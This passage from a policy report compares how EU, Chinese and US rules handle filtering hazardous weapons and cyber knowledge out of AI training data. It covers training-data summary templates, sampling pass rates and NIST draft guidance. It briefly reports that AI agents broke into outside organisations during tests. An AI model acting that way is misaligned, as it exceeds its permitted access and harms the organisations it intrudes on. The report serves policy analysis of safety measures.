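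It fails because Measure 4.2 separately forbids making a model available while its risks are unacceptable, and under Measure 5.1, whether the safeguards are adequate depends on how the company distributes the model.

The company tests a version without refusals, because an attacker would have one. The model still reaches the CBRN tier. Filtering now would mean training a new model from scratch on a smaller corpus. Unlearning would be much cheaper, but the company would have to show that fine-tuning doesn't reverse it. The company could also publish a smaller model that stays below the tier, or offer the large one only through the interface.

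If the company had filtered before pretraining, it would be in a better position, but it would still have to prove that the filter worked. Chen and colleagues' experiment showed that high classifier accuracy would not be enough. The company would need to attack the finished model by fine-tuning it on relevant papers, and then give it those papers in a prompt or through a search tool. If the model stayed below the tier, the company could publish it. If the model reached the tier only when given the papers, the company would have to argue that few attackers could find them.

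The Code puts the formal decision just before release, when filtering the training data is too expensive. A company that wants to publish weights therefore has to decide whether to filter before it knows what the model will be able to do. The Code helps a little by requiring signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. Measure 4.2 mentions withdrawing or recalling a model, but a company that has published weights can only take down its own download page and can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

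### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Before then, the AI Office relied on technical discussions with providers, which the Commission still describes as a first tool of choice.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Two days after the requests went out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described their subjects to a news outlet. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she named protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside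 safety recommendations, and monitoring of use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention filtering hazardous data.

This is understandable because the requests came weeks after AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Those incidents have dominated enforcement since. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a further round of questions in November about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

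The AI Office can examine a filter. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Article 91 of the Act allows it to demand information, including on how a provider trained a model. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model directly through an API or the source code. Direct evaluation would be a better check on a filter than a request for information.

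A recital of the Act also provides for stronger measures, including requests to mitigate identified systemic risks and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (SpringLex, 2024). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier referred to these powers on 11 September. The Commission could in theory press a provider to remove hazardous data, but for a finished model that would amount to asking for a new one, and restricting the release would be quicker.

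Much still depends on what providers report about themselves. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as those about computing power and evaluation results. Claims about filtering would also need to be verified, and they are harder to check because the evidence is a huge corpus that only the provider holds.

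### Biological models

Biological sequence models are the most directly relevant to pathogen design, but they may fall outside these rules. Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, which the Commission's guidelines define largely by their ability to generate human language.

In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) traces the problem to paragraph 17 of the guidelines, which treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Qureshi and colleagues add that the guidelines exclude models built specifically for "physical systems", which describes protein models fairly well. They conclude that ESM3, a prominent family of protein models, does not appear to be meaningfully regulated by the Act.

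The text of the Act is less clear. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models with systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. This suggests that some biological models could qualify. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

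Hopkins proposes two ways to bring these models into scope. The AI Office could treat protein and DNA sequences as a form of language, or it could use paragraph 20 of the guidelines, which makes an exception for other models that show significant generality. The first reading is strained because, as Qureshi and colleagues point out, the guidelines mention speech and justify the language test on the grounds that language allows a model to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Paragraph 20 looks more promising because ESM3 performs many different tasks, although they all concern proteins.

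Even under a broad reading of "language", the guidelines might not cover the ESM3 model that matters most, the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. Qureshi and colleagues attribute about 10²⁴ training operations to this model, but Hopkins gives that figure for the largest, which is much more plausible. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. With the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report, this gives roughly 6.5 × 10²¹ operations for the smallest model, well below the guidelines' threshold. The larger models are available only through the developer's interface, which has its own safety filters.

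Bringing biological models into scope would not necessarily lead to filtering either. Qureshi and colleagues describe restricting access as the typical mitigation. It would also be hard for an open protein model to pass Measure 5.1's robustness test with filtering alone. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on public viral sequences took little compute and undid most of the filtering's effect.

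## What EU training-data summaries reveal about filtering

Article 55 and the Code's safety chapter apply only to models with systemic risk. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act separately requires providers of all general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source models, to publish a summary of the content used for training. These summaries contain very little information about whether a developer removed hazardous material, mainly because the European Commission designed the form for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data.

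### What providers must publish

The template that the European Commission published on 24 July 2025 is mandatory and is the sole guidance for these summaries, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers therefore can't choose another format, although they can decline to sign the Code. They must make the summary public by the time the model goes on the market and post it wherever they distribute the model. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to count as its provider has to describe only the data it added.

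The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office can now fine providers that don't comply. It may check whether they have filled in the template correctly, but it doesn't check whether particular works were in the training data.

The template has three sections. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model and broadly describes the data, including its languages and approximate size. The second covers the data's sources: public datasets, private and licensed datasets, websites that the provider crawled (copied automatically), user data, and synthetic data, which other AI models generated. In the third, on data processing, the provider explains how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, and may add other information.

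In its notice, the Commission justifies these questions on grounds of copyright, data protection, non-discrimination, fair competition and scientific research. Research comes closest to safety, because the Commission wants academics to be able to assess the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". But no field in the summary covers dangerous capabilities.

### Where a hazard filter might appear

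Section 3.2 of the summary covers the removal of illegal content. This overlaps slightly with hazardous data, since terrorist content can include instructions for making weapons. But most of what a biology filter targets is lawful science, so a provider would not have to report removing it.

The section excludes data selection, giving the example of selection "to increase the capability of the model". A hazard filter has the opposite purpose, so a provider could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover it. That argument would make little difference, because the papers would still be legal. That leaves the optional section 3.3, which the Commission encourages providers to use for information that helps people exercise their rights.

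The list of crawled websites is of limited help in working out what a provider filtered. Providers must name the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, while smaller companies may stop at the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list doesn't show which pages the provider later discarded. It also gives only the main domain, so an entry for nih.gov could mean patient leaflets or a large archive of biomedical papers. If a domain is missing, the provider may have filtered it out, never visited it, or taken too little from it to reach the cut-off.

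The size figures are too coarse to show whether a provider filtered its data. For text, the provider ticks one of three ranges, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. Suppose a provider started with 17 trillion tokens and removed 8.42% of them, the share of documents that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist caught in the main phase of training. It would have about 15.6 trillion left and would still tick the highest range.

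The field for large public datasets is the most likely to reveal filtering. A provider that used only part of a dataset must indicate "the general approach to selecting those parts". A developer that removed virology papers from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, has used only part of the archive, so it arguably has to mention the filter. But a phrase like "safety filtering" would probably satisfy the requirement. The field also covers only datasets that make up more than 3% of the public data of their type, and a specialist collection of biology papers would usually be smaller than that.

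### An example: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's EU release. OpenAI describes the training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and mentions safety filtering again for public datasets and crawled websites. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl. The template requires a list of domains, but OpenAI gives categories, including academic and patent repositories and government resources. It wrote "N/A" in the template's optional box. OpenAI says its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material.

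OpenAI's summary shows that it removed some text before training for what it classes as safety reasons. It also shows that the sources included scientific and technical repositories, so hazardous papers could have entered the corpus. Hazardous knowledge could also have entered through synthetic data, because OpenAI used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to generate some of the training data, and an older model could reproduce knowledge that a filter had removed from web pages.

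OpenAI doesn't say what "safety" covers. It might mean virology, bomb-making, child abuse material, abusive language or some combination of these. OpenAI also doesn't give the share of documents removed or any test results. The wording would fit a filter that removed every paper on pathogen transmission or one that removed only pornography. It also doesn't appear to be specific to this model, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* has the same sentence about safety filtering.

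There is better evidence about cyberattack elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the model, with the right tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them. OpenAI may still have removed security material from the training data, since Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill after Moonshot's cuts. "Filtered for safety" therefore doesn't mean that a model is unable to do dangerous things.

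### An open developer's summary

The Swiss National AI Institute filled in the same form very differently for Apertus 1.5. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names and links to the large datasets and points to a complete list of the rest. The institute has published the code that prepared the text for the first version of Apertus and says the code for version 1.5 will follow. Under illegal content, the summary describes a classifier that removes toxic documents, and it links to the data behind the classifier. The summary doesn't mention weapons, pathogens or cyberattacks.

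Apertus 1.5 therefore probably had no hazard filter, because developers this thorough would likely have mentioned one. Outsiders could also check by downloading a random sample of the datasets, running a keyword blocklist over it and estimating how many documents discuss ways of modifying viruses. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-6 Astra.

If the institute started filtering out hazardous data, this much openness would let anyone compare the original public datasets with the filtered version and recover the missing documents. An attacker could then retrain the model on them. An open developer that filters may have to keep part of its method private or accept that the filter will be easier to undo.

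### How researchers have graded the summaries

The first summaries were slow to appear. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google released major models in the second half of 2025 with only very brief descriptions of the training data. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a similar document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model but had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

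They divided the template into 242 metrics, such as whether a provider names its crawlers. They gave each metric zero, half or full marks, with more weight for the more important ones. The results produced two scores, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
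|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

These scores are a reasonable guide to how well a developer filled in the form, but they show almost nothing about hazard filtering. Only four of the metrics concern section 3.2. One of them, with a weight of 15, deducts marks if the provider includes information about data selection. The two metrics for the optional box have a weight of 1 each. A provider that described its virology filter under 3.2 might therefore lose more marks than it could gain by describing the filter in the optional box. The problem lies with the template, since Blankvoort and colleagues were following the Commission's instructions.

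A high score can also mean that the developer had little to disclose. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires few details. Correctness is also hard to judge from outside. In *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, the research group at Trinity College Dublin that publishes these assessments, gave OpenAI full marks for correctness on data processing, although outsiders can't inspect the corpus. In *Apertus v1.5* (2026), its assessment of the newer Swiss model, the lab gave 100% for data processing to a summary that doesn't mention hazardous material.

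Many more summaries came out around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count on 7 August. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that the lab thought needed a summary but couldn't find one for. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which is typical of the large American developers. None of the lab's lists includes a Kimi model, so Moonshot's own announcements are still the best public information about what it removed from its training data.

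Providers often answer even the template's existing questions poorly. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, and xAI's summary for Grok described no measures against child sexual abuse material. The AI Office is investigating compliance, according to the lab, which cites Euractiv. Unless the AI Office insists on proper answers, providers would probably answer a new question about hazard filtering vaguely too.

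### California's version

California's training-data law, AB 2013, comes closer to requiring disclosure of hazard filtering. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians, whether free or paid. The law firm ECJ counts twelve types of information that developers must publish, including whether they cleaned or processed the data and for what purpose. Since this isn't limited to illegal content, a developer that removed pathogen research to make its model safer would, on a natural reading, have to disclose that.

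In practice, companies' answers under California law are even shorter than in the EU. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a single statement for all its public systems, says the company processes data "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models". It doesn't mention safety filtering, although OpenAI's EU summaries do. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* lists "content filtering" as a processing step but doesn't specify what is filtered, which is about as much detail as OpenAI gives in its EU summaries.

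### A field for hazard filtering

A small addition to section 3 of the EU template would make hazard filtering visible. The provider would state whether it removed lawful material to limit dangerous capabilities. If it did, it would tick the subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or cyber) and the stage of training, and choose a broad range for the share of documents removed. The template already uses tick boxes and ranges for other matters. A provider could answer "no", because the Act doesn't require filtering, and that answer would still help a platform decide how to host an open-weight model.

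The share of data removed would not show whether the filter worked. A provider could complete the summary in full even if its filter had no useful effect on the trained model, as happened with one of Chen and colleagues' filters. The field should therefore also cover whether the provider tested the filter's effect, either by comparing the model with one trained on unfiltered data or in some other way.

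The Commission has said it will review the template where necessary in light of experience and technological change, but requiring more detail about filtering would raise a legal difficulty. According to its notice, the Commission requires specific details only where people need them to exercise rights under EU law. A copyright holder meets that test easily, but a safety researcher would have to rely on the freedom of science, which the notice recognises. Providers could also argue that Article 53(1)(d) covers only the content they used for training, not what they left out, although section 3.2 of the template already deals with removed material.

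Providers would certainly cite trade secrets. The notice includes a promise to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", which includes how they filter it. xAI made a much broader version of this argument when it sued California in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public".

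The argument has not succeeded so far. In March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (Brittain (2026), *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes the claim that California was taking the company's property as too abstract at that stage. The case is on appeal to the Ninth Circuit (IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)), where the Knight Institute, which works on free speech, filed a brief in July supporting transparency (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). The ruling is preliminary and rests on American law, so it does not settle the question in Europe.

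The trade-secret objection is strong for keyword lists, classifier thresholds and lists of removed documents, because publishing these could help competitors and show attackers what to look for. It is much weaker for a few tick boxes and a broad range, which would disclose less about a filter than Moonshot has already volunteered about its cuts. Providers of models with systemic risk could put the sensitive details in their confidential reports to the AI Office. Smaller open-weight models fall outside that reporting system, so the public summary matters more for them.

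## China's source checks, sampling and pass rates for training data

Chinese standards set numerical limits for training data, unlike the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 96% of a sample from the finished corpus must pass a manual check. These limits apply almost entirely to political, social and commercial content. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate Chinese document, tells developers to keep weapons data out of training but sets no numerical limit or test for this.

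### How a recommended standard gains force

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and several other departments released a binding regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 17 requires a security assessment from providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, the Measures left the process and criteria for that assessment unclear.

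National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, supplied the criteria. It released TC260-003, a "technical document" on basic safety requirements for generative AI, on 29 February 2024. A technical document ranks below a national standard and has no legal force of its own. But Geopolitechs classes TC260-003 with the technical documents that regulators back and companies widely follow, as distinct from those that promote good practice in an industry. TC260-003 was the only official document with detailed criteria for the assessment. In it, TC260 told providers to submit their assessment report when they filed their service with the regulator.

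The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China (SAMR and SAC) then issued two recommended national standards (marked "GB/T"), which took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654-2025 builds on TC260-003 and covers generative AI services as a whole. GB/T 45652-2025, SAMR and SAC's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers training data in more detail.

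GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, so a provider can ignore it without breaking the law, but the provider still has to pass the filing process that the standard supports. It could try to show in some other way that its service is safe, but that would probably be slower and riskier. The EU's Code of Practice is similarly a voluntary way to meet a binding duty.

Both standards apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public through an interactive interface, a programmable interface or similar means. A developer that only posts model weights for download doesn't clearly fit that definition. If a developer also runs a chatbot on the same model, as many Chinese developers of open-weight models do, the standards cover the chatbot's training data.

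The rules are harder to apply to a company that builds its service on someone else's model, because it may never see the model's training data. TC260-003 required such companies to use a model that had already gone through filing. Geopolitechs pointed out that strict enforcement would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then building on Meta's Llama 2. The models chapter of GB/T 45654 no longer includes the filing requirement.

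### The checks in order

A company that wants to add a large Chinese-language science forum to its corpus must first check a random sample of the forum's content for illegal or unhealthy material. It can do this by hand, with keywords or with a classifier. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not collect from the forum.

Neither standard sets a minimum sample size for this check. If 8% of the forum's pages were bad and the company looked at only 100 of them, it would find five or fewer bad pages, and so pass the forum, about 18% of the time.

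The result also depends on what the company treats as one source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. A forum with 600 bad pages out of 10,000 fails because its share of bad pages is 6%. If the same 10,000 pages are part of an otherwise clean open-source dataset of a million pages, the share is 0.06% and the dataset passes.

After collection, the company samples the forum's data again and must not train on it if the share is above 5%. This second check can catch a source that wrongly passed the first check. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) had proposed a single assessment and a blacklist of sources that failed it.

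The company must then filter all the data it has kept and remove illegal and unhealthy content. GB/T 45652 also requires it to record what the filter did and to use separate tools for each language. A looser earlier version, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), required providers to identify and record risky content, and mentioned "adequately" filtering it out as one way to make harmful outputs less likely. The final text added the 5% limit and the duty to filter all data.

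The final step is to check a sample of 4,000 items from the training data, with a required pass rate of 96%. Neither figure has changed since the 2023 draft, and both appear in TC260-003 and the two national standards.

| Check | Amount examined | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before collection | A random sample of any size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Each source, after collection | A random sample of any size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy |
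| Data after filtering (GB/T 45652 only) | At least 1,000 items | No illegal or unhealthy items, unless the provider recorded them and kept them out of training |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, with keywords and classifiers | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |

GB/T 45654 calls for sampling 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text, images, audio and video, while GB/T 45652 calls for sampling 4,000 items from the training data as a whole.

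TC260-003 made the pass marks requirements, but GB/T 45654 moved them to an appendix, which the Chinese original, SAMR and SAC's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), labels as informative. Under that standard, a provider has to filter all its data, but the 96% test is only a suggested way to check the filtering. GB/T 45652 has the same figures in its main text, and a provider that misses them does not conform, so a company that claims to follow both standards can't treat 96% as optional.

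If only 1% of the raw data was bad, the corpus would pass the last two checks without any filtering, so passing them doesn't show that the filter had any effect. The check on 1,000 filtered items is stricter because it has no percentage allowance. GB/T 45652 is even stricter about fine-tuning data, which should contain no known risk content after the provider filters it.

### The 31 risks

An item passes or fails according to a list of 31 risks in five groups. TC260-003 introduced the final list, and GB/T 45654 repeats it almost word for word.

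| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values (8) | Inciting subversion of state power; endangering national security or harming the national image; inciting separatism; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; other content prohibited by law |
| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
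| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; violating business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other commercial violations |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Endangering physical or mental health; using someone's likeness without permission; damaging reputation; damaging honour; infringing privacy; misusing personal information; other violations |
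| Failings in services with higher safety needs (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user |

In the 5% rule, "illegal and unhealthy information" mainly means the 29 risks in the first four groups. The last group concerns services such as medical information and critical infrastructure.

Some weapons material would fail under this list. A bomb-making manual from an extremist group would count as promoting terrorism, and the entry for content prohibited by law would cover any text that another Chinese law bans. But a reviewer who followed the list would normally pass a tutorial on finding memory errors in software, or a journal article on the mutations that help an influenza virus spread between mammals, because neither promotes terrorism, discriminates against anyone or damages a reputation.

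The recommended keyword library has the same gap. TC260-003 and GB/T 45654 both describe a library of at least 10,000 keywords that needs to cover only the first two groups of risks. The suggested minimum is 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each of the nine in the second, or 2,500 in total. A provider could use many of the remaining 7,500 for the names of pathogens, toxins and laboratory techniques, but neither document requires or recommends this.

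A sentence in the general provisions of TC260-003 tells providers to pay attention to the risk that generative AI could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. The sentence was not in the 2023 draft, and the requirements of GB/T 45654 include no equivalent. Even in 2024, the sentence had little practical effect on training data, because it is in chapter 4 and the assessment that providers had to submit covered only chapters 5 to 8.

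More recent rule-making still focuses on values. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration consulted on draft rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), providers would have to use training data that conforms to core socialist values and reflects traditional Chinese culture. They would also have to clean and label their data and guard against tampering.

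### The weapons clause in the AI Safety Governance Framework

Of these Chinese documents, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) comes closest to asking for hazardous-data filtering. It calls for strict selection of training data to exclude "sensitive data" from high-risk fields such as missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 gives its reason in the framework's list of risks, warning that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, obtain or use such weapons.

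The clause is guidance and leaves most practical questions open. "Sensitive data" could mean only secret or controlled information, or it could include published research that would help a weapons programme. A developer who chose the narrow meaning might remove almost nothing, because secret documents should rarely appear in a web corpus. The clause doesn't mention cyberattack, although TC260 discusses cyber weapons alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in its passage on misuse. The clause also sets no sample size or pass mark and describes no test of the finished model.

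TC260 also recommends removing features that people might abuse and tracing how people use AI systems, to keep anyone from using them to make weapons of mass destruction. These measures suit a service that a company runs itself, so the data clause matters much more for an open-weight model.

TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the new version keeps the overall structure of the first, including the chapter on technical measures, but refines the classification of risks and adds principles for grading them. It also has a stronger warning about weapons. According to the text quoted in China Daily (2025), extremists or terrorists could use AI to "acquire relevant know-how" and even to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, undermining existing controls.

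*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as a standards roadmap that reflects growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. A future standard could therefore give assessors a way to check compliance with the weapons clause. The easiest way would be to add weapons knowledge to the existing 31 risks and keep the current sampling test, but that test would almost never detect it.

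### Why a pass rate misses rare hazards

The manual check works well for the content it was designed to find. With a pass mark of 96%, a sample of 4,000 items can contain up to 160 failures and still pass. If 5% of the corpus is bad, the sample will contain about 200 failures on average, and the corpus will pass only about 0.2% of the time. If 3% is bad, the sample will average 120 failures, and the corpus will fail less than 0.1% of the time. A sample of 4,000 is therefore large enough to distinguish these two cases, even in a corpus of billions of items.

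Now suppose that one document in 100,000 contains hazardous weapons knowledge. The chance that a random sample misses all of them is the chance of missing on one draw, multiplied by itself 4,000 times:

(1 − 0.00001)^4,000 ≈ 0.961

The sample therefore contains no hazardous documents about 96% of the time. The match with the 96% pass mark is a coincidence. A corpus of 500 million documents would contain 5,000 hazardous ones, and the reviewers would usually see none of them. If they found one, it would count as one of the 160 permitted failures.

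The company would need to check about 300,000 documents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one hazardous document. If it checks 4,000 and finds none, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,300, which could still leave up to 375,000 hazardous documents in the same corpus.

The keyword and classifier check would sample 10% of this corpus, or 50 million documents, which is enough to include about 500 of the hazardous ones. But the software has to be set up to detect weapons knowledge, and the 98% pass mark would still allow a million failures. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents would also produce about 500,000 false alarms, a thousand for every hazardous document in the sample. It could still be useful as a first screen, but the share of documents it flagged would give almost no indication of how many were hazardous.

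Percentage limits also suit some harms better than others. If 4% of a corpus is insults about people from a certain region, cutting that to 1% should make the model noticeably less likely to repeat them. But a handful of documents may contain the one step an attacker needs to build a weapon, and a capable model might learn almost as much from 1,000 copies of a weapons recipe as from 5,000.

The effect of a pass-rate test depends heavily on how broadly the rule defines the hazard. *Deep Ignorance* used a broad definition, and its two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the final phase of training. Under that definition, the unfiltered data would fail a test that requires a 96% pass rate, but a developer could pass by removing about a fifth of the flagged documents. The model could still learn a great deal about the hazard from the other four-fifths.

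A better test for rare hazards would measure how many the filter misses. An assessor could add 1,000 known hazardous documents to a copy of the corpus, run the filter and count how many remain. If 50 did, the filter would catch about 95% of documents like those, and a corpus that started with 5,000 of them would still contain about 250. The added documents would have to resemble the real ones, unlike the synthetic ones that probably misled Chen and colleagues. The assessor would still need to test the trained model.

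Chinese providers must already filter all their training data, so they could add a classifier for weapons knowledge without a new kind of process. It would be harder to find reviewers who can recognise dangerous virology and to decide who may hold the test documents.

### Compliance and enforcement

Providers do much of the checking themselves. TC260-003 lets a company carry out its own assessment or hire an outside body. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part must all sign the report. One person can fill two of those roles.

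A company can also submit a report that admits the service doesn't meet some requirements, but it has to explain why for each one. It can offer proof that another measure achieves the same effect, or describe its plan for meeting the requirement later. The overall conclusion can then be that the service partially meets the requirements. TC260-003 does not specify whether the regulator should refuse a filing on that basis.

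The 2025 standards describe the checks in more detail, but many of the checks rely on the provider's own records. To check the 5% rule, for example, an assessor looks at at least 10% of the provider's records of source assessments. This can reveal missing records or a source that the provider used despite a bad result. But an assessor who never draws a new sample from the source is less likely to notice that the provider's reviewers were careless.

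Outsiders have little chance to judge how well these measures work, because providers send their assessment reports to the regulator and don't have to publish the results under either TC260-003 or the main requirements of GB/T 45654. Companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped draft GB/T 45654, so large developers probably thought they could meet its figures, although CSET's translators have doubts about enforcement.

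Regulators can check a model's answers much more easily than its training data, because they only need access to the service. GB/T 45654's suggested tests include questions the model should refuse at least 95% of the time and others it should refuse no more than 5% of the time. The questions to refuse need to cover only the first two groups of risks, on socialist values and discrimination. A model could therefore pass even if it answered a question about modifying a virus in detail.

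This system gives companies strong reasons to filter political content carefully and much weaker reasons to filter weapons knowledge. Some companies filter more than the standards require. For example, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro, although the 31 risks don't explicitly include hacking techniques.

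## United States guidance, state laws and bills

Congress has passed no law giving an agency broad power to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The most specific federal advice on hazardous-data filtering is in draft guidance that the government seems never to have finished. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks but let them choose their own safeguards.

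### Where the NIST drafts place filtering

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST, published a first draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Both drafts are voluntary guidance and set out seven objectives, from anticipating misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it.

Filtering appears in an appendix table of example safeguards, as the first of several ways to improve a model's training, but not among the objectives or the practices listed under them. Both drafts use the same sentence, which gives biological sequence data and known sexual abuse images as examples of what to exclude. The first draft cites only one source for this advice, a study of child sexual abuse material in training data. The institute had little else to cite, since *Deep Ignorance* came out a year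 later.

Biological sequence data is an odd example for this guidance, which covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters and broad training data. Most models trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences are too small or too specialised to be covered, including all the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues tested. Scientific papers and laboratory protocols would probably matter more for a large language model.

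The U.S. AI Safety Institute's drafts handle timing better than the EU's Code of Practice, which puts the formal decision just before release. The institute advises developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training by looking at similar models already in use, then list the ways attackers might use those capabilities and plan mitigations. For example, if existing models of a similar size help novices with virology, the developer would know to consider a filter while still assembling the training data.

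The second draft is less strict than the first in several places, but it covers filtering in more detail.

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering as an example | First item under improving training | Same wording and position |
| Limits of filtering | Only general warnings that safeguards vary in effectiveness | Three specific limits for chemical and biological data |
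| Filtering criteria | Share them in regular public reports | Share them "when possible" |
| Deciding on release | Set a risk threshold for each threat and release only if the risk is adequately managed | Weigh costs and benefits, and consider changing or delaying release if the risk is not adequately managed |
| Last resort | Possibly not developing the model at all | Possibly delaying development |

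The institute's advice to share filtering criteria goes further than the EU's public summary, which has no field for hazard filtering. A developer that followed the advice would say what kinds of material it removed and how it decided what to remove. It would not need to publish its keyword list, because the institute also advises against disclosing details that would make a safeguard ineffective.

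### The limits the second draft admits

The second draft adds an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, which says that filtering out material such as viral and toxin data may reduce some risks while preserving useful abilities. The appendix gives three limitations. A model may generalise from the biology left in its training data, an attacker who steals the weights can fine-tune the model on the excluded data, and legitimate researchers may lose model abilities they need.

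The protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues later supported the first two. But the appendix mentions fine-tuning only in connection with stolen weights. Attackers do not need to steal the weights of an open-weight model, so the limitation is more serious than the appendix suggests.

The institute mainly proposes tiered access for researchers who need the missing abilities. Ordinary users might go through a basic identity check, while those who want riskier capabilities would also have to prove that they work for a suitable institution. Tiered access works only if the developer runs the model itself.

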